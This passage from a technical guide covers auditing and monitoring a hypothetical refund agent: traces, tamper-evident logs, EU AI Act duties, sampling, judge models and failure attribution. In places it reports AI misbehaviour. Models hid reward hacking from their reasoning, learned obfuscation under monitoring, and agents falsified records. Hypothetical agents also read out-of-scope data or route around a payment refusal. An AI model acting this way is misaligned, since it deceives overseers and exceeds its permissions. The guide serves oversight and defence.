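| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
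| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The claim of "less than 3%" overhead is based on the average of the three percentages, 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Three runs are few for this comparison because a model's response time varies from run to run. Zheng and colleagues do not report that variation, so the extra 1.1 seconds on the coding task could be partly chance. The figures also leave out the price of the second model. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead of AgentTrace as minimal but give no measurement, so readers cannot tell from these two publications which tool has less overhead.

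The shop could use both. AgentSight would show that a payment request left the machine even if the agent's own log did not mention it, but not which version of the refund policy applied or what happened at the bank. AgentSight also needs access to the machine running the agent, which a company that rents a finished agent from a vendor usually lacks. In that case, the shop can still record requests at a gateway, a service that all calls to its own systems must pass through. The log survey describes a design by Mishra and colleagues in which such a gateway records on whose authority each call was made, which would fill the permission gap.

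### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

Records from different tools are hard to combine if they use different field names. OpenTelemetry, an open project, provides a common format for logs, metrics and traces, and its semantic conventions fix the names and meanings of the fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span for an agent's run, with fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the settings and the tokens used. They distinguish the model requested from the model that answered, which matters because the provider can change which dated version a general name such as "gpt-4" refers to.

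That edition always requires the type of operation and the provider, and it requires the agent's name, version and conversation number when the application has them. The messages to and from the model, its instructions and the list of available tools are opt-in, so the software records them only if somebody switches them on. The documentation warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. The tables have no field for permissions.

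A shop that followed the conventions with default settings would therefore know that refund-agent 3.2 ran for four seconds and used 2,100 tokens. Its record of the disputed refund would include the identifiers and the model and agent versions, but not the inputs, the authority, the alternatives or the observed effect. The shop can add its own fields, but other companies' tools will not be able to interpret them.

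The conventions are also unfinished. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article on the site of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, that they still had the status "Development", and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* gives the same account, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the new location. Field names may still change, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows. Otherwise a query that uses the new names will miss older records without warning, and analysts could mistake renamed fields for a change in the agent's behaviour.

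The same name can also mean different things in different logs. One framework might log a tool call when the agent requests it, and another when the tool has finished. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that in attempts to convert different agents' logs to one structure, entries of the same form could stand for different events.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

After the complaint, the finance department needs to know that nobody has altered the record since March. A cryptographic hash function helps to check this by turning any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two different texts with the same fingerprint.

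In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

If someone changes the refund in record 500 from 45 to 40 euros, h(500) changes, and so does every later value, because each is computed from the one before it. An auditor who noted the latest fingerprint last week will get a different result when recomputing the chain.

Someone with full control of a log could change record 500 and recompute all the later fingerprints, or delete the most recent records, and the chain of fingerprints would still be consistent. A shop that keeps such a log should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint and the number of records to someone who cannot change the log, such as an outside auditor. If the shop's agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, spread evenly, and the shop sends these every hour, the number of records that someone could still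 alter undetected grows from zero just after one update to about 83 just before the next.

Checking a single old record against the latest fingerprint takes long in a chain, because the auditor has to recompute every step in between. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The software hashes each record, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, the shop supplies the record and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. The auditor combines them step by step and compares the result with the root noted earlier. Since every level halves the number of fingerprints, the proof for N records needs about log₂ N of them:

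log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9

For one million records, which the refund agent would produce in 500 days, 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each are enough, a total of 640 bytes. The auditor also doesn't have to see any other customer's record. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same construction.

Neither method proves that a record was true when it was written or that the log was complete. If the agent's software records "refused" when the agent paid, the chain protects the false entry just as it would a correct one. If AgentTrace fails to write an event and lets the agent continue, the chain links the entries on either side, so the fingerprints don't reveal that an entry is missing. Agents have also falsified records of their own work, including transcripts in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform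 Hugging Face.

The agent should not be able to change its audit trail. It can send entries to separate storage that accepts additions but no edits or deletions, under an account the agent does not control. This limits later tampering, but the agent's software is still the only source of information about what happened.

The system that receives an agent's action usually keeps its own log, which provides an independent check on the audit trail. Suppose the audit trail shows 1,200 refunds on one day and the payment service shows 1,203. Matching them by reference number and amount identifies the three payments without a decision record. Comparing only the totals is weaker, because a missing entry and an invented one cancel out. A refund that appears in the audit trail but not at the payment service is either a false entry or a payment that failed.

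The payment service cannot confirm the 800 cases that the agent turned down that day, because a refusal causes no payment. The shop can at least detect missing cases by comparing those refusals with the number of conversations its website recorded. To check that the agent told the customer what the record contains, the shop has to compare the record with the messages that the website delivered.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

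The disputed record gives the reason "Order dated 20 February, within 30 days", and the date matches the order record. That match doesn't show that the agent decided for this reason. A model produces its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the reasoning describes what determined the decision. The agent might have been swayed by the customer's threat to post a bad review and then written down a more acceptable reason.

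In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit faults in the scoring of their training tasks. They did so on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test settings their reasoning mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

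An agent's reasoning can still be very useful for detection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to check another model for two ways of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. They also found that training a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning could lead it to keep cheating while its reasoning looked harmless. A company that penalises what its agent writes in the reasoning field of the record may therefore lose that field's value as evidence.

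*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models can shape their reasoning at will by asking them to solve problems while following an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in about 3% of cases, compared with about 62% when the instruction concerned its final answer. This makes it less likely that the models tested deliberately disguise their reasoning. The result is consistent with the findings on hints, because a model can leave out an influence without intending to.

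These results support using an agent's stated reasoning as a lead for investigation. If the agent writes that it is ignoring the policy, the shop should investigate at once, but reasoning that looks sound is only weak evidence that the agent followed the policy. The rates come from artificial tasks and from models that their makers have since replaced, so they do not measure how often stated reasons are misleading in a refund service today.

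The shop can test the reason by replaying the case. Suppose it runs the agent 50 times on the stored inputs and 50 times on the same inputs without the "last updated" date. If the agent pays in 40 of the original runs and 2 of the altered ones, the date mattered. If it still pays in 38 of the altered runs, something else led to the payment, and the shop could next remove the customer's threat. The shop can't run this test if the record lacks the exact inputs, the prompt or the model version, or if the provider has withdrawn the model.

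The field also needs a label for where its text came from. Some providers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and some tools reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. The log survey describes one such system, Watson, which uses a second model to infer possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. According to the survey, such text is further from the evidence than anything the agent wrote. Without a label, an auditor could mistake the second model's guess for a statement the agent made at the time.

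### Storage, sampling and privacy

An agent's full traces are large because the agent often resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. Assuming 200 kilobytes per trace, the shop's 20,000 conversations would fill 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year. Decision records of 5 kilobytes for the 2,000 refund cases would take 10 megabytes a day, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. The shop can also store the instructions and tool list once per version and put only the version number in each record.

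Given these figures, it makes sense to keep every decision record but only some of the full traces. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) suggests three ways to limit the volume as part of a general framework from IBM Research: recording a random sample, recording more when something unusual happens, and keeping valuable traces longer. The paper does not test how much evidence each method would lose.

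Sampling can leave few records of rare behaviour. A fault in one of every 10,000 conversations occurs twice a day in the shop. If the shop keeps a random 1% of traces, it will capture the fault about once in 50 days. Complete records are even rarer when the behaviour involves two agents and each agent's traces are sampled separately. If the shop keeps 10% of each agent's traces, it will have both halves of a case only 1% of the time. Sampling by case number, so that the shop keeps or discards all the traces of a case together, raises this to 10%.

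Software that chooses at the start of a run whether to keep its trace cannot base that choice on how the run will end. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for the sampling decision at that moment, including the provider, the model and the type of operation. None of them shows whether the agent will pay a refund. To keep all traces that end in a refund above 80 euros, the shop has to hold each trace until the run is over. Recording more after an alarm has a similar weakness, because the steps that led to the alarm may already be gone.

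Privacy, like cost, is a reason to record less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives three reasons for caution about recording prompts: users may enter personal information that they do not want sent to a monitoring service, the texts can be very long, and sending them may slow the application. A log of refund conversations would contain addresses, order histories and perhaps a customer's account of an injury from a broken kettle. It can also contain information that customers never see. The log survey cites research on AgentLeak, a test that looked for sensitive data in messages between agents as well as in final outputs, because checking only the outputs can miss exposure inside the system.

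Leaving the content out can make faults harder to trace. In August 2025, limits on engineers' access to conversations slowed Anthropic's search for the causes of degraded answers. One compromise is to store the content separately from the rest of the decision record, encrypt it, give auditors access case by case and delete it after a fixed time. The record keeps the times, versions, authority, action and effect.

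Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the links after it. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the text in the chain and keep the text elsewhere, so the shop can delete the text and leave the chain intact. The shop should add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could hash a list of likely texts, such as every customer's name with "refund refused", and find the one that matches. The drawback is that nobody can replay the decision after the text is deleted.

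### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure, and AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products. A shop's refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses it professionally.

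| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
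| 26 | Deployer | Monitor operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months in the same way, suspend use if the system may present a risk, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, as a rule within 15 days of learning of them |

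Article 12 states the purpose of logs but leaves their contents largely open. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require logs for other high-risk systems to record the alternatives, authority or stated reasoning needed to examine the disputed refund.

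Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Someone who learns after eight months that a system rejected their job application could find the logs already deleted. Data-protection law may require a company to delete personal data even sooner, and it takes precedence over the Act on this point.

Article 72 comes closest to addressing emergent behaviour. It requires the provider's monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems. But the Act does not give the provider a general right to those systems' logs, so if two companies' agents together produce a bad outcome, each provider may hold only part of the evidence.

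A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it within 15 days, or within 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that overwrites its prompts without keeping the old versions would find this last rule hard to follow.

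Most of these duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit, and the second to AI in regulated products.

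ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was a draft international standard in 2025. A finished standard could settle what Article 12 leaves open, but following one creates a legal presumption of compliance only if the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements it covers.

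## How to audit decisions from the record

A decision audit is a systematic check of a sample of decision records against stated criteria. It gives the shop an estimate of how often its refund agent decides wrongly, and a set of faulty cases to investigate. At 2,000 refund decisions a day, the agent makes about 60,000 in a month. To audit one month, the shop would take these steps:

1. Define the unit, meaning what counts as one decision.
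2. Write the criteria that a sound decision must meet.
3. Draw a sample of records.
4. Judge each record in the sample.
5. Estimate the rate of faults among all 60,000 decisions.
6. Trace the causes of the faults.
7. Fix the causes and check that the fix worked.

### Units and criteria

Before it draws the sample, the shop has to choose whether to count single decisions or whole cases. Either unit can work. Suppose a customer asks three times for a refund on a 70-day-old order, and the agent refuses twice and then pays. An audit of decisions counts two sound refusals and one fault, while an audit of cases counts one faulty case. With either unit, reviewers should see the whole case, because a reviewer who saw only the third decision would miss that the agent gave in after repeated requests.

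The criteria should cover the outcome and the steps leading to it separately. Suppose another customer's kettle broke after 12 days, so the policy entitles her to a refund, and the agent pays. But to check her story, the agent opened an injury claim she had sent to the shop's insurer. The claim contains medical details and is outside the agent's declared scope. An audit of outcomes alone would pass this decision, but Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent operations, class unauthorised tool use as an anomaly in its own right.

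| | Sound path | Faulty path |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct outcome** | The refund is due, and the agent checked only the order and the policy | The refund is due, but the agent read the injury claim to decide |
| **Wrong outcome** | The courier recorded a false delivery date, and the agent refused a refund that was due | The agent misread a date and paid for a 70-day-old order |

The bottom-left case harms a customer although the agent did nothing wrong, so an audit of paths alone would miss it. Path criteria work best as limits, such as "the agent used no data outside its scope". A criterion that prescribes an exact sequence of steps would fail an agent just for checking the policy before the order instead of after it.

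Reviewers also need a third verdict for records that don't contain enough evidence to judge. Wang and colleagues warn in their log survey that this can happen even with detailed logs. If reviewers find 12 of 600 records faulty and cannot decide on another 30, the fault rate in the sample is between 2% and 7%.

An audit of a multi-agent system can start from MAST, a published taxonomy of 14 failure modes. To build it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read 150 traces from five systems that wrote programs or solved maths problems. The experts started without a checklist and stopped when further traces showed no new kind of failure. In each of three rounds, three annotators then labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. The table gives each mode's share of all the failures found in 1,642 traces.

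| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
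| Verification (24%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

An AI model assigned most of these labels, so the smallest shares are the least certain. The list also can't replace the shop's own criteria, because Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed only if the system misses its task objective. The refund based on the injury claim met its objective, so it wouldn't count as a failure under their definition.

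### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample gives every record the same chance of selection, which is 1% for a sample of 600 from 60,000. If 3,000 of the decisions are refunds of more than 80 euros, the sample will include only about 30 of them, too few to say much about the most expensive mistakes.

Stratified sampling divides the records into groups and draws a random sample from each. For example, a shop might take 300 records from each of two groups.

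| Group | Decisions | Sampled | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds over 80 euros | 3,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| All other decisions | 57,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% |

Large refunds make up only 5% of the decisions but half of the sample. Their fault rate was 5%, compared with 1% for the other decisions, so weighting each group by its real size gives an overall rate of 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.2%. Pooling the samples would give 18 faults in 600, or 3%, which is far too high because it counts large refunds at ten times their real share.

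Risk-weighted sampling gives each record its own chance of selection, which might rise with the amount paid or the number of times the customer complained. The estimate then weights each faulty record by one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated number of faults = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over all faulty records in the sample

In the stratified example, each large refund had a 1 in 10 chance of being sampled, and each other decision had a 1 in 190 chance. The estimate is 15 × 10 + 3 × 190 = 720 faults, which is again 1.2% of 60,000.

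By concentrating on risky records, the shop learns more about large refunds but estimates the overall fault rate less precisely. The standard error of the 1.2% estimate is about 0.55 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for a simple random sample of the same size, because each fault found among the ordinary decisions now counts as 190.

To calculate the weights, the auditor needs to know each case's chance of selection. If the auditor picks cases because customers complained about them, the chances for the other cases are unknown. People who were wrongly refused tend to complain, while people who were wrongly paid rarely do, so the auditor would see hardly any overpayments. Cases chosen because of a complaint or a suspicious record are still worth reading, but they should be reviewed separately and left out of the estimate. A payment without a decision record has no chance of selection,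 which is one reason to match the audit trail with the payment service's log before drawing the sample.

### What a clean sample proves

The 3/n rule, often called the rule of three, comes from asking how high the fault rate p could be if n random, independent decisions contain no fault. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

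(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. To rule out a fault rate above 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 fault-free records. At three minutes per record, the review would take 1,500 hours.

One fault in the sample raises the bound on the fault rate to about 4.7/n, so the same assurance would take about 47,000 records. The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. A reviewer who catches only 77% of them needs about 39,000 clean records instead of 30,000.

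Similar records provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a fraud ring sends the shop the same story from ten accounts, the agent will probably treat all ten alike. In the extreme case where every record has nine near-copies, 30,000 clean records provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent ones would, so the bound is 1 in 1,000.

### Rules, judge models and human reviewers

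A fixed rule that compares the purchase date with the policy limit would have caught the refund on the 70-day-old kettle. The rule costs almost nothing to run, so the shop can apply it to all 60,000 decisions and avoid sampling error. But no simple rule can establish whether a customer's description of a broken kettle is plausible or whether the agent's reply promised too much. Those questions need a human reviewer or a judge model, which is an AI model that scores or classifies another AI system's records.

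Human reviewers disagree too, and simple percentages overstate their agreement when faults are rare. If two reviewers each find fault with 10% of records, they will agree on 82% of records by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 94% of records and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. The MAST annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88 in their final rounds, after about ten hours spent solely resolving disagreements. On two systems that were not used to develop the MAST list of failure types, kappa between human annotators was 0.79.

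Cemri and colleagues also tested a judge model, OpenAI's o1, against the experts' labels. They gave it a trace and the MAST definitions, with or without worked examples.

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity (share of real faults it flags) | Precision (share of its flags that are real) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 89% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Definitions and examples | 94% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

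Examples helped a good deal, but a judge that always answered "no failure" would have scored 84%, compared with the 94% achieved here, because the figures in the bottom row imply that only about 16% of the judgements involved a failure. The same figures imply that the judge passes about 97% of sound cases (its specificity). If 1% of refund decisions were faulty, a judge with these error rates would flag about 3.6% of records, and four out of five flags would be wrong.

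The test set was small because the agreement studies covered only 21 traces in all. The traces came from programming, maths and general research tasks, where a fault may be easier or harder to recognise than in a conversation about a kettle. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and a current model may well do better, but the shop would have to test that on its own records.

A sensible approach is to apply fixed rules to every record, run a judge model on every record or a large sample, and have people review a smaller random sample, partly to measure the judge's errors. The judge should receive the original order and policy, because it may repeat the agent's mistake if it has only the agent's account of them.

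### Correcting for the judge's errors

The share of records that a judge flags is not the fault rate, since it includes false flags and leaves out missed faults. If p is the true fault rate, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

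Suppose the judge flags 1,800 of the month's 60,000 decisions, or 3%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate of faulty decisions is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. About 614 of the flagged decisions are faulty and 1,186 are sound. The judge has missed about 68 other faulty decisions.

When faults are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps the flagged rate at 3% and the sensitivity at 0.90.

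| Specificity | Estimated fault rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.98 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% |

By contrast, a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 would raise the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.5%. Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of human work. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 500 sound records, its specificity could be anywhere from about 0.96 to 0.99, a range that covers every specificity value in the table.

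Both values can also shift in production, for example when the provider updates the model behind the judge. Suppose that specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97 while the refund agent does not change. The judge now flags 4% of decisions, and a team that still uses the old value will calculate a fault rate of 2.3%. It will conclude that the agent's fault rate has doubled and look for the cause in the agent instead of the judge.

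The shop can avoid relying on last year's measurement of the judge's error rates by having people review random samples of both flagged and unflagged decisions every month. Suppose they check 200 of the 1,800 flagged decisions and find 68 faulty, or 34%. They also check 400 of the 58,200 unflagged ones and find none. The flagged group contributes 0.03 × 34%, or about 1.0%, to the overall rate. By the rule of three, the unflagged group could contribute up to 0.97 × 0.75%, or about 0.7%. The true overall rate is therefore probably between 1.0% and 1.7%, which is a wide range for 600 human reviews, and the sample of flagged decisions adds some further uncertainty.

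### Replaying a run

To find out what caused a faulty decision, the team can replay the case repeatedly, with and without a change to one input, such as the misleading date in the record of the disputed kettle. The software answers the agent's tool calls with recorded results, so the replay pays no customer a second time. A small difference between the original and altered runs could easily be chance, such as a drop from 40 payments in 50 runs to 35 in 50.

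Changing one input at a time can miss a cause when another input is enough to produce the same decision. If the misleading date and the customer's threat of a bad review would each be enough to make the agent pay, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so neither appears to be a cause. The team would have to remove both to see their effect.

Recorded tool answers also stop being usable once the agent departs from its original path. If it looks up a different order in the replay, the record contains no answer to that query. The team then needs a copy of the database as it stood at the time, or a simulated one, and errors in either can make the result less reliable.

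### Assigning a failure to an agent and a step

When several agents work on a case, a failure often begins before the step where it becomes visible. Suppose the refund agent pays 45 euros in step 3 and passes the case to the replacement agent in step 4 without mentioning the payment. In step 6 the replacement agent ships a new kettle without checking the payment log. The double compensation appears in step 6, but the omission in step 4 made it likely.

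Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have prevented the double compensation, so by their rule the decisive error is the refund agent's mistake at step 4. Step 6 may still be the best place for a repair, because a required check of the payment log would also catch refunds that an employee had made by hand.

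The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 126 come from systems generated by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which took them 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They judged from the logs what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the systems, so the labels may contain errors.

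Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors using three methods. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, at 53.5%, and going step by step was best at finding the step, at 14.2%, so these often-quoted figures come from different methods. On the generated systems, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing.

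Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may act many times in a run. A method can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

Later methods give the model more structure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which traces information backwards from the point of failure, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and has a model judge which of up to four candidate steps would have rescued the run if corrected. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the steps connected to the final result by handoffs or by distinctive content, such as a recurring order number, and has a model read only these steps in detail. The table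 shows how often each method found the exact step.

| Method | Model | Given the right answer to the task? | Magentic-One runs | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | No | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | No | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 29.3% | 54.8% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 32.8% | 52.4% |

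The best methods now find the exact step in a little under half of all 184 runs. Using a newer model is not enough on its own to find it in the rest. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given the whole log at once, it found the step in only 3.4% of the Magentic-One runs, which average 52 steps.

Published scores also do not always replicate. Liao and colleagues list an earlier method, CHIEF, at 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs and 45.6% on the generated systems. When Luo and colleagues reran it with two current models, it scored 10% to 14% on the first set and 37% to 41% on the second, even though they gave it the right answers. The models differed from those in the original test, which may explain part of the drop.

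Failures are still hard to locate in long runs. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in 22% to 24% of cases and came within five steps in 33% to 36%.

Some reported figures are much higher, but they are for failures that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with injected errors, but in only 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another benchmark. With the content words masked, it still found 86.8% of the injected errors, so planted errors may have a recognisable form that natural ones lack. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the failures came from.

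These tools are more useful for narrowing a failure down to a few candidate steps than for picking out a single one. On 126 natural failures, RecordRoute's top three candidates included the labelled step 77.8% of the time. The runs had only about nine steps each, so three random picks would have included it 34.6% of the time. The tools may also be better at showing which agent causes the most failures across many runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three of the original GPT-4o methods identified that agent, despite their poor results on single runs.

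### Acting on the findings

The team needs more than an agent's name and a step number to decide what to change. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, argues that analysts should also ask what type of failure occurred and what triggered it. The shop should change the form of the note if the refund agent withheld the payment from it, but a better note will not help if the replacement agent received the information and ignored it.

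Some failures come from how the agents' work is organised. Cemri and colleagues found that ChatDev, a team of programming agents, often made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. Adding a check against the task's overall goal, while keeping the same underlying model, improved task success by 15.6%, though many failures remained.

The shop can replay the faulty cases after a fix, but this only tests whether the agent now handles the cases the team already knew about. To learn whether the overall fault rate has fallen, the shop needs a large new random sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.2% to 0.6% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 3,900 random records from before the fix and as many from after it. An audit of 600 records can find faults worth fixing, but it is too small to confirm that a fix halved the fault rate.

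### Faults that no criterion names

An audit can miss emergent behaviour because it finds only what its criteria describe, and emergent behaviour is by definition something nobody specified. The creators of MAST, for example, kept reading until no new failure modes appeared, but they do not claim that their list is complete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different parties and keep private information, and found several failure modes with no counterpart in MAST, including "undiscovered capability".

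Forcing an unfamiliar failure into an existing category can also hide it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which agents trying to reach consensus anchored on a midpoint, which did not fit any single MAST mode. The paper assigns the case to the nearest mode, 2.4, which it describes as agents holding different interpretations of the same target. In the original list, 2.4 is withholding information, so anyone who later counted failures by number would combine two different kinds of failure.

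The best reply is to have people read some records without a checklist, as the six experts did before MAST existed. The shop could draw 50 complete cases at random each month and ask a reviewer to note anything surprising, including in cases that passed every criterion. A sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including a behaviour at least once if it occurs in 2% of cases, but only a 5% chance if it occurs in 0.1%. Reviewers can therefore use open reading to discover fairly common behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but only if they recognise it as odd.

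When a reader finds a new behaviour, the team can write a criterion for it and apply that criterion to older records that have the necessary fields. The team should estimate how often the behaviour occurs from a fresh random sample, because the cases that suggested the criterion all show the behaviour and would make it look more common than it is.

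## How to detect a change in behaviour that nobody defined in advance

Audit criteria cover only faults that somebody has already described. To notice other changes, the shop can compare what its refund agent does this week with what it did in a reference period, and have people investigate the differences. This comparison doesn't require a definition of the fault, but it does require measurements that change when the agent's behaviour changes.

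### Turning traces into numbers

A feature is a number or category computed from a trace. The table lists features the shop could compute from the records it already keeps.

| Feature | How to compute it | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool shares | Each tool's share of all calls | The agent looks up fewer orders for each refund it pays |
| Tool order | Share of each pair of consecutive calls | It pays first and reads the policy afterwards |
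| Data reached | Tables, files and addresses opened in a run | It opens injury claims to settle refund cases |
| First-time actions | Combinations of tool and target that the baseline does not contain | It edits a customer's account |
| Attempts after a refusal | Share of cases in which a refusal is followed by another route to the same goal | The payment service rejects a refund, and the agent issues a voucher instead |
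| Run length | Steps, tokens or seconds per run | It goes round in circles, or gives up early |
| Type of task | Share of conversations in each group of similar requests | Customers use it to write complaints to the courier |

Some of these measures overlap, but each can catch something the others miss. For example, an agent that reads the policy before paying makes the same share of calls to each tool as one that reads it afterwards, so only the order of calls distinguishes them.

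In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) computed 16 features per trace, covering tokens, latency, the path taken, prompts and the model used. In the two detectors they examined most closely, the numbers of tool calls, steps and agents influenced the result more than latency or prompts did.

However, failed runs can be either longer or shorter than successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a customer-service agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks. The shop should therefore keep a separate baseline for each type of task.

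### A refusal followed by another route

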